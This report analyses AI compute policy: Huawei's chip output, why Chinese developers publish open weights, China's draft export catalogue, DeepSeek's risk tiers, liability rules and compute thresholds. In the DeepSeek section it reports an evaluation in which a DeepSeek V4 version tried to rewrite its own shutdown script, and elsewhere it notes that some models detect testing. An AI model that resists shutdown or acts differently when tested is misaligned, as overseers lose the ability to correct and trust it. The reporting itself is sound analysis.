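The most useful measure of Huawei's production would be the computing power it produces each year in chips with no foreign dies or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its 2026 total overstates what China can sustain because it includes about 430,000 older chips that depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Nvidia will produce more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei through 2028, even at the ends of the forecast ranges most favorable to Huawei. If Huawei exceeded 5% of Nvidia's output by then using only Chinese components, the forecast would be wrong and the critics' case would be much stronger.

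Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes far more memory than analysts expect. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100 equivalents, about 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but it could meet many of China's needs.

The best test of performance would be to train the same model on Ascend and Nvidia chips and compare the time, electricity and total cost, including failed runs and engineers' wages. A successful V5 would be good evidence that Huawei has solved the problems that stopped R2, provided DeepSeek pretrained it on Ascend and disclosed how many chips it used. Market share will be a poor test of quality as long as Beijing decides who may buy from Nvidia.

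None of these figures would show whether the controls caused the improvement. For HBM, researchers could compare CXMT's expansion plans from before December 2024 with what it built afterwards. If it built much more HBM capacity than it had planned, and its plans for ordinary memory changed little, the HBM controls probably sped up the Chinese substitute. If it mostly kept to its earlier schedule, Huawei would probably have had a Chinese supplier at about the same time without the controls.

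## Whether restrictions increase or reduce open-weight releases

A developer that can't get enough chips from Nvidia or Huawei can publish its models' weights so that other people can run the models on their own chips. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, while the best American models are closed, and some researchers think the chip controls are part of the reason. Restrictions on the models themselves could reduce open-weight releases. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on its most advanced models, and in December DeepSeek listed conditions under which it would keep weights private.

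### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Chip controls could encourage open weights because serving users takes a lot of chips. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says that Chinese start-ups with limited access to chips struggle to meet demand while also training their next models. Suppose a company needs 6,000 of its 10,000 chips to serve users. If it publishes its weights and half the users move to other hosts, it frees 3,000 chips for research. It also loses those users' fees, so this makes sense mainly for a company that finds chips harder to get than money. In 2024, Liang Wenfeng described DeepSeek as roughly that kind of company.

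Other companies' behavior only partly fits this explanation. ByteDance, which has more chips than most of its Chinese rivals, kept its leading Doubao models closed through 2025, but it also had a huge audience for its own apps and so less need of the publicity that a free model brings. Alibaba fits the explanation badly because it has one of China's largest cloud businesses, yet Jin and colleagues report that it published the weights of over 100 Qwen 2.5 models in 2024. Webster suggests that people who use Qwen may then buy more from Chinese cloud companies, which would give Alibaba a reason to publish even with plenty of chips. Meta also published its Llama models while running some of the largest computing clusters in the world.

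Open weights also help Chinese developers reach foreign users who distrust Chinese online services. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers sends no data to China. In January 2025 DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores and Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights. Chinese developers would have this reason to release weights even without chip controls, though tension between China and the United States probably strengthens it.

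Giving a product away is also a common strategy for latecomers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the first broad chip controls, and Chinese labs hurried to respond. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many of them first built on Llama. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 then showed that a free release could attract a lot of attention from investors and engineers. Jin and colleagues write that the start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot moved from mixed strategies to more open ones. If DeepSeek's success prompted that change, the chip controls contributed only indirectly.

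Liang gave reasons like these in the interview where he complained about chip bans. He said that a closed model protects a lead only temporarily, and that publishing earns a company respect and helps it attract talent.

The Chinese government supported openness well before the chip controls of October 2022. Xi Jinping's July 2026 call to "encourage open source and openness" uses wording that Webster traces to a 2017 government AI plan. Jin and colleagues find official support for open, collaborative innovation as early as 2015, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 encouraged open-source communities. The chip controls can't have caused that earlier support, but earlier US restrictions may have influenced the 2021 plan. After Washington put Huawei on a trade list in 2019, the company lost access to parts of Google's Android system, and OpenHarmony, an open operating system, reduced Huawei's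 dependence on Android.

| Reason for publishing | Does it depend on the chip controls? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chips to serve users | Largely | Companies that lose access to chips publish more of their models |
| Distrust of Chinese online services | No | Companies that sell mainly abroad publish more than those that sell mainly in China |
| A latecomer's need for attention | Only if the controls keep companies behind for longer | Companies publish less once they catch up |
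| State support | Slightly, through earlier US restrictions | Companies publish more after new government plans, even if their access to chips stays the same |

Several of these reasons probably apply to DeepSeek at once. The contrast with the United States is also less sharp than Webster suggests in writing that American companies keep even their trailing models closed. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, and Google gives away its smaller Gemma models.

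### Forks on GitHub after US policy events

Jin and colleagues looked for a link between US policy and open AI in data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user who "forks" a project copies it into their own account, often to modify it. Jin and colleagues counted weekly forks around four events:

- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidises American chip factories
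- the first broad chip controls, on 7 October 2022
- the wider controls of 17 October 2023
- the controls of 2 December 2024, which covered high-bandwidth memory

They compared the weeks around each event with the last week before it, in five-week windows, and used projects unrelated to language models as a comparison group. Weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project in the series they associate with China and 0.012 in the series they associate with the United States. The difference, 0.131, is one extra fork per project about every eight weeks.

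Jin and colleagues inferred each user's country from the time of day, assigning forks made between midnight and 17:59 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study kept those times, it would assign to China any fork made during the morning in New York or the working day in Berlin. The Chinese series would include much of the activity in Europe and India.

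The unequal split of hours also affects the size of the increase. If forks were spread evenly over the day, the Chinese series would contain three times as many as the American one, so the same percentage rise in both would add three times as many forks to the Chinese series. The reported rise is twelve times as large for China, so the number of hours alone doesn't explain it. Interest from programmers in other countries could explain part of the remaining difference.

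A bigger problem is that new Chinese models came out soon after the rules. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, about three and a half weeks after the last of the four events. The rule can't have prompted DeepSeek to build the model, since the final training run alone took nearly two months. Similarly, the Chinese model ChatGLM3 and DeepSeek's first coding model both came out within three weeks of the October 2023 rule. Jin and colleagues trimmed the most extreme 1% of their data, which limits the influence of any single popular project, but a new model also brings users to the many tools for running and adapting it. The comparison with other software doesn't correct for this, because a new language model has little effect on unrelated projects.

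The CHIPS Act is an odd event to include, since its subsidies did not reduce China's supply of chips. It could have served as a check, because if restrictions cause the increase, forks should rise much less after the subsidies than after the controls. Jin and colleagues say that the gap between the two series was widest around the controls that directly limited access to compute, which supports their explanation. But the headline figure averages the four events, which hides this difference.

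Even with perfect country data and no new models in the windows, forks would measure how many people wanted to use open models rather than whether companies decided to publish more of them. Jin and colleagues also show that the number of Chinese open models grew rapidly after 2022, but Chinese companies were releasing many more models of every kind after ChatGPT. Better measures would be the share of its new models that each company publishes and how long it waits to publish them. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres offers a chance to use these measures. If a lack of chips for serving users leads companies to publish, those that lose rented capacity abroad should publish a larger share of their models than those that never relied on it.

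Outsiders may also improve a published model at their own expense, which could be especially valuable to a developer with few chips. Jin and colleagues examined 1,981 American and Chinese open models on a public leaderboard, 189 of them official releases and 1,792 adaptations. The best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat official models of similar size. Selection probably explains part of this, because the best of 207 adaptations of one small Qwen model will look good partly by luck or because somebody tuned it for the test. The advantage was greatest for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and shrank as models grew, so outside adaptation helps a developer least with its largest models.

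### China's draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies need permission to export or may not export at all. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, including 23 in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data, and behind agents that serve national defence, core government work and key information infrastructure.

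China's draft rules would restrict exports in a wider category without banning them. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that this category could include models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. DeepSeek V4 and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 have 1.6 trillion parameters, so officials would have to judge whether their capabilities qualify.

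How a company makes a model available abroad matters as much as its size. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* sets out the ministry's explanation:

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| A programming interface, app or website | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight model that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
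| Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Exports of open-source AI technology | May qualify for simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing |
| A Chinese company's own cloud or computing centre abroad | May qualify for simpler procedures |
| Local installation of a restricted model abroad | May need permission |

The weights of Kimi K3 are already public, so the draft does not restrict them. It is less clear whether it would restrict the weights of a future model of the same size. Those weights would not be public until the company released them, and automatic licensing for open-source exports would serve little purpose if releasing the weights exempted them from the controls. A company might therefore need a licence for the initial release. Automatic licences are normally a formality, but applying for one would notify officials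 of the release and give them a chance to intervene.

The draft gives developers some reason to keep their largest models on their own servers, because online access needs no licence. But since November 2026, US policy has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent large amounts of computing power abroad, which makes it harder to serve foreign users directly. A developer might find hosting a model simpler under Chinese law but publishing its weights more practical.

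The proposal is milder than some of the options officials discussed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access, including access to unreleased models. The ministry said in the October draft that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

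Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way, and they must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. The requirement covers transfers of ownership or control to foreign companies and licences to use Chinese technology abroad.

Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. In the same July speech, Xi also called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain controllable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop open releases, since the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware and the authorities closely monitor the internet. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason. Chinese officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4 or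 Kimi K3, so they presumably judged the risk acceptable.

Competition could also weaken China's support for open releases. Analysts told Global Times that China, once mainly an importer of technology, now also exports it and needs to stop its core technologies from leaking out. A country that is behind gains from sharing because its developers need users and can learn from others. As it catches up, it has more to lose when rivals copy its methods. If the chip controls keep China behind, they may also prolong its support for open releases.

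### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on the most serious risks from its models. The Chinese news article *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reported that the document was gone from the company's website the next day, though users had saved copies. The removal makes it uncertain whether DeepSeek will follow the details of the policy.

The document begins by restating DeepSeek's commitment to open weights. It then separates permission to offer a model online from permission to publish its weights, so a model could pass one assessment and fail the other. DeepSeek would test each model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, it would compare the model with the strongest open-weight models and with a set of frontier models. The detailed account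 by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives these conditions:

| Tier | The model's level in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Further risk analysis, safety measures, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
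| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models | Analysis must show a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

The ethics committee must also approve open releases at L3, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). The further analysis compares a model's remaining risk with "red lines", levels of danger that DeepSeek would not accept. DeepSeek takes the red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety.

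Testing a model only through its hosted service can understate the risk of releasing its weights, because the service can block dangerous requests and answers with filters that do not come with the download. In November 2026 Concordia AI published an evaluation of a version of DeepSeek V4 that the company had commissioned. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them.

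DeepSeek's standard moves because it depends on how a model compares with others. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skills and the frontier models score 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 falls into L2. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1 and needs only an ordinary assessment. Each release could make the next one easier to justify, even as the total risk grew. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one had a similar effect. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this by requiring assessors to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as the amount it adds.

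The tiers would also make it easier for DeepSeek to publish while it trails the American frontier. A model that is six months behind in every risk area cannot reach L3. If the chip controls maintain that lag, they keep DeepSeek's models in the tiers with easier conditions. If DeepSeek caught up, it would have to justify publication under a much stricter standard.

It is hard to predict how strictly DeepSeek would apply the policy. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. But the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the strongest models.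 Outsiders might not be able to tell whether DeepSeek withheld a model because it was dangerous or because the company wanted to sell access to it.

No known law required the policy, but China's draft catalogue and European law may have encouraged it. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models names nearly the same four areas of "systemic risk" as DeepSeek, which also uses that term. This is only weak evidence of European influence, because AI companies and safety researchers in many countries discuss the same dangers.

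A company can also keep publishing models but release less dangerous versions. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent both recently announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A simple count of open models would not show this effect of safety concerns on what companies publish.

### Exemption in Europe and liability in the United States

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of its requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must generally prepare technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence, with information about the model's architecture and use, do not have to provide the technical documentation or inform those companies, but they still need the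 copyright policy and the summary.

This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than half that compute, so it could qualify. Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which puts it over the threshold. The exemption therefore gives developers a slight incentive to release the weights of smaller models, but not of the largest ones.

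Above that line, open and closed developers formally have the same duties, but some are harder for open developers to fulfil. A company that discovers a serious flaw in a hosted model can change or suspend the model. If it has published the weights, it can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch. It may also struggle to learn of serious incidents, since it doesn't know everyone who runs the model.

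There is little sign yet that the exemption has increased open releases. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, just over seven months before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and Chinese companies had many other reasons to release models openly. Paperwork is also a small part of the cost of developing a large model.

The EU's exemption for open models could discourage developers from publishing weights under a licence that charges companies for hosting the model. This compromise would bring in revenue without requiring the developer to run more chips, so it should appeal to a Chinese company short of them. But EU law reserves the exemption for models that people can use, modify and share freely, so a developer that charged hosts would probably lose it.

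The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a company asked an AI agent to tidy up its files and the agent broke into a supplier's computers, the supplier could seek compensation from the model's developer. It is less clear whether the developer would be liable if a criminal deliberately used the model for an attack, because the user would have intended the attack.

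One reason to fear that liability would end American open releases is that developers have less control over open models than closed ones. The developer of a closed model can monitor its agents, block a dangerous action and suspend a customer, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights can remove every safeguard. Concordia AI found that the model it tested misbehaved more than three times as often without the provider's guardrails, which suggests that this difference matters.

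Charging for the risk is also harder for open-weight developers. A closed developer that expects to pay $50 million a year in damages and has 10 million paying customers can cover the cost by charging each customer $5 more a year. A developer that gives its weights away has no such income from the people who download them. If it were also liable for adaptations, its liability would depend on how other people changed its models. On the leaderboard that Jin and colleagues studied, adaptations outnumbered official models by more than nine to one.

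Supporters of liability can reply that these are reasons to take more care before publishing, because the people an agent harms did not choose to run it. A developer can test its model with the guardrails removed, publish a weaker version or buy insurance. Small models that can do little harm would carry little liability. Some companies also profit indirectly from open models and could treat damages as a cost of doing business. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run open models, and it has argued for open weights as a source of American leadership.

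Whether restrictions reduce open-weight releases would depend largely on who is responsible for a model after someone else changes it. Under California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, anyone who spent more than $10 million on a sufficiently large adaptation would have taken on the developer's duties for the new version. The original developer would have kept some responsibility for cheaper adaptations. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption protects a university researcher better than a company that publishes a model to attract cloud customers.

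Liability would be most likely to stop American open releases of powerful agents, especially if the original developers remained responsible for what others did to the weights. It would probably not end open releases altogether. Developers would be much freer to release weights if liability covered only unmodified models and the law gave some protection to those that had tested their models properly. They would still have to consider the cost of defending lawsuits they expected to win.

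American liability could also shift releases to other countries without reducing the total much. A victim may struggle to collect damages from a Chinese start-up with no American business, even though American companies could still download its models. Jin and colleagues find that researchers at American companies already mention Chinese models in their papers, but the models rarely appear in US patents. They suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese models in patents for legal and political reasons. Some of the gap may be due to delay, because US patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing and DeepSeek's R1 came out only in January 2025.

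### Countries that rely on published weights

Countries without a leading AI developer have the most to lose if both Chinese and American companies publish fewer open-weight models. A ministry in Brazil or a hospital in Indonesia can run published weights on its own computers without sending its data abroad, and it can be sure of continued access. PBS News reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from some of its most powerful models. The restrictions were later lifted, but they showed that foreign customers of a closed model can lose access because of a US government decision.

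AsiaOne notes that China's exemption for online access could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba continue expanding abroad. Customers willing to send their requests to a Chinese company would keep access to the models, but the exemption would be less useful to a government agency that must keep its data in its own country. Similarly, ChinaTechNews says DeepSeek's tiers could leave people who run models locally with older or less capable ones.

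Local users would fall behind quickly if developers stopped publishing stronger open-weight models. If the best open-weight models were six months behind the frontier and closed models kept improving, local users would be eighteen months behind after a year without stronger releases. Other suppliers might fill part of the gap. France's Mistral publishes some of its models, and the US Department of Energy has started an initiative to provide open models for science. But training a replacement for the largest Chinese models would still require far more chips than most of the affected countries have.

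Neither the Chinese nor the US government could recall weights that people had already downloaded. Local developers could keep adapting them for particular languages and tasks, and small models would probably benefit most from this.

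## Whether chips and models are designed to stay under thresholds

Many AI rules apply only above a numerical threshold. The EU's extra duties start at 10^25 FLOP, those of California and New York at 10^26, and US chip controls at stated levels of performance. A company whose chip or model would be slightly above a threshold may design it to stay slightly below. Nvidia has clearly done this with chips. The evidence that developers do it with models is much weaker, partly because they have other good reasons to use less compute.

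### How economists measure clustering

In France, for example, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and take on various other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found a sharp drop in the number of firms between 49 and 50 employees. Without those duties, one would expect the numbers to be nearly equal.

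Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes well away from the threshold, then use it to predict the numbers close to the threshold. Suppose the curve predicts 200 firms with 49 employees and 195 with 50, but the actual numbers are 330 and 90. Then 130 extra firms are just below the threshold and 105 are missing just above it. The missing firms matter as much as the extra ones, because some sizes are popular for reasons unrelated to the law.

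Other researchers later compared French firms' self-reported headcounts with payroll records and found much less bunching in the payroll records. Some firms had apparently changed the headcount they reported rather than the number of people they employed. AI regulators could have the same problem, since they rely on developers' own compute figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

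### Nvidia's chips for China

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance. That score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An A100 does 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992.

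| Chip | Points | Connections (gigabytes a second) | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | None |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Connections, 2022 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | None |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Connections, 2022 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Points, 2023 |

Since a chip had to reach both limits, Nvidia only needed to slow the connections on the A800 and H800.

The October 2023 rule dropped the connection limit, so both chips became restricted. It also added lower thresholds that combined the points with "performance density", the points divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For a chip as dense as the H20, restrictions began at 2,400 points, and the H20 scored 1.3% below that. Nvidia prepared two smaller chips for China at about the same time. The L2 scored 1,544 points, just under a threshold of 1,600, and the L20 had a density of about 3.1,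 just under a threshold of 3.2. It is very unlikely that all three chips fell within 4% of different thresholds by coincidence.

Nvidia maintained or improved the features that the rule did not limit. The H20 has full-speed connections and 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the standard H100, and it reads that memory faster. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though it was poor for training them. In April 2025, Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20 based on the speed of its memory and connections. Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, reportedly read its memory at 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the new limit of 1,400.

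Nvidia's case is unusually clear because the limits and the chips' specifications are public, the company sold faster versions of the same chips elsewhere, and it said openly that it had designed the Chinese versions to comply. Outsiders rarely have similar evidence about a model, because developers don't train a second version for countries without a threshold, and many don't publish how much compute they used.

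### How to estimate a model's training compute

Outsiders can estimate the compute if they know the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes a model one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

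Multiplying six by DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens gives an estimated training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's own count of operations per token gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, mainly because it includes comparing tokens with each other, which the formula leaves out.

If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the legal threshold. The mixture-of-experts design therefore kept the model below it. But DeepSeek had ample reason to choose that design regardless of the threshold, since it saved most of the cost of training.

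V3's distance from the threshold is also evidence against avoidance. A developer that cared only about staying under 10^25 FLOP could have used nearly three times as much compute and built a better model. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, pretraining would then have taken about five and a half months instead of less than two. The shortage of chips explains V3's compute budget much better than a European duty that did not apply until August 2025.

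### Whether models cluster below 10^25 or 10^26

No public data clearly show models bunching below either threshold. This is only weak evidence that developers are not designing models to stay under the thresholds, because bunching would be hard to see even if it existed.

There are few models to count, and estimates of their training compute are rough. If ten developers each stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations and outsiders' estimates were wrong by up to a factor of two, those estimates could fall anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. The cluster just below the 10^25 threshold would no longer be visible, and several models would appear to exceed the threshold. Even for developers' own figures, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines allow a 30% margin of error.

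A single model near a threshold can also be misleading evidence of avoidance. The comparison that Magic published in September 2026 implies that DeepSeek V4 used about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 80% of the EU's threshold. That figure comes from multiplying two rounded numbers and covers only pretraining, so the true total could easily be above the threshold.

How much bunching to expect just below a threshold depends on how much compute developers give up by staying under it. A developer that wants to use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but stops just under 10^25 loses a third of its compute. If methods halve the compute needed every eight months, it can make up the loss in about five months, but a developer that wants 10^26 would have to wait 27 months. Frontier labs are therefore unlikely to stay under 10^25 to reduce paperwork, while a smaller company that would only just exceed it might.

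European law also gives developers less reason to keep a model just under the compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it does not pose such a risk. Because the threshold only creates a presumption, developers and the Commission have less reason to dispute whether a model falls slightly above or below it.

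A convincing test would need developers' actual compute figures from before and after the EU agreed its threshold in December 2023. If many developers were avoiding the threshold, models just below 10^25 should become more common after that date and models just above it less common, mainly among developers that sell in Europe. The same pattern should not appear around numbers with no legal meaning, such as 5 × 10^24.

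### How many models cross the lines

Fewer models above a threshold than forecast could be another sign that developers are avoiding it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models developers will release above each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Estimated models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
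| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The projection assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, with 30–40% of it going to train models for release. It divided that compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, when most compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

Because those proportions come from before either threshold took effect, the forecast is a rough guide to what would happen if developers ignored the rules. Kumar and Manning warn that the rules might discourage developers from releasing models above the thresholds, in which case their forecast would be too high. But a count below the forecast would not prove that developers were avoiding the thresholds, because compute could grow more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed, or developers could need less of it for each model.

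If the totals grew at a constant rate from April 2025 to the median forecast, there would be about 65 models above 10^25 FLOP and 11 above 10^26 by December 2026. Any count for late 2026 depends on outside estimates, and a recent disclosure suggests that some of these are too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in early December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

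A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That figure is at least ten times too high for most of that year's Claude models, but McCandlish's statement allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably did exceed 10^26 FLOP.

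These Claude models are weak evidence of avoidance, although they seem stronger than DeepSeek-V3 because California and New York both use a 10^26 threshold. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. A company trying to stay below the threshold probably wouldn't ask for a lower one. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low figures to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could now stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in any one training run, even if it put no limits on its own research. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments.

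A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models every year and still miss models as capable as those it once covered. Regulators who worry about a particular ability would need to lower the threshold over time, while those who want to cover only the few strongest models would need to raise it.

Anthropic wants the American threshold lowered, while Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU's to 10^26. The Commission can already change the EU threshold without new legislation. Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But one company's very large training run could then release its rivals' unchanged models from their duties.

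### Modified models, reinforcement learning and inference

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. If they all took on the original developer's duties, a hospital that adapted a model to its own records would have to assess systemic risk. But exempting them all would let a company make a model far more dangerous without becoming responsible for it.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For DeepSeek-V3, that limit is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so its limit is nearly 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original took, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

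Ordinary adaptation falls far below the one-third limit. DeepSeek's post-training of V3, for example, took about 0.2% of the model's training chip time. The rule will matter more if companies start doing heavy reinforcement learning on other developers' models, and it gives them a second threshold to stay under.

Reinforcement learning has already become a much larger part of training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast from about April 2024 as in the previous two years. Leading labs turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models at roughly the same time.

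The EU and California both count the compute used for reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, but outsiders find it hard to estimate. It depends on how many attempts the model made at each practice task and how long each attempt was, which developers seldom publish. The simple formula for pretraining compute doesn't account for either factor.

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU threshold and the revoked American one both count training compute but not inference compute. Some of the compute behind a system's capabilities therefore goes uncounted, even when the developer reports everything the law requires. Whether this is avoidance depends on the developer's motive, and better answers are usually reason enough to use more compute at inference.

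### Parameters, revenue and capability tests

| Yardstick | When a developer knows the figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Ignores better methods and inference |
| Parameters | Before training | Ignores the amount of training |
| Revenue | After the financial year | Measures the company, not the model |
| Capability tests | After training | Depend on who tests the model, and how |
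| Perplexity | After pretraining | Ignores later training |

China's draft export catalogue would set its threshold by parameter count, which anyone can check once a model's weights are public. But parameter count is a poor guide to training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 66% more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but used about a tenth of the compute to train.

California's strictest duties apply only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and take in more than $500 million a year. The revenue threshold is hard to game because few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. But it could miss a lab like DeepSeek, which has a hedge fund's backing and could train a powerful model long before earning much from it.

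Capability tests come closest to measuring what safety regulators care about. They also give developers less reason to use technical tricks to stay under a threshold, since a model that can help a novice attack a power grid is dangerous however its developer trained it. But a developer learns the result only after building the model, testers may miss some of what the model can do, and older tests become too easy as models improve. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

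The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, which stays useful for longer than any single test. Epoch AI also compares ECI scores with training compute to estimate how much improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. Legislators would still have to decide which score indicates a dangerous level of capability.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure that falls between compute and capability tests. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 predicts about as well, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

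Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up.

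Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits because it reflects improvements in data and methods. If a developer learns to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the perplexity stays the same. Perplexity can also be measured before reinforcement learning begins, and unlike a benchmark score, it does not reach a maximum after a year or two.

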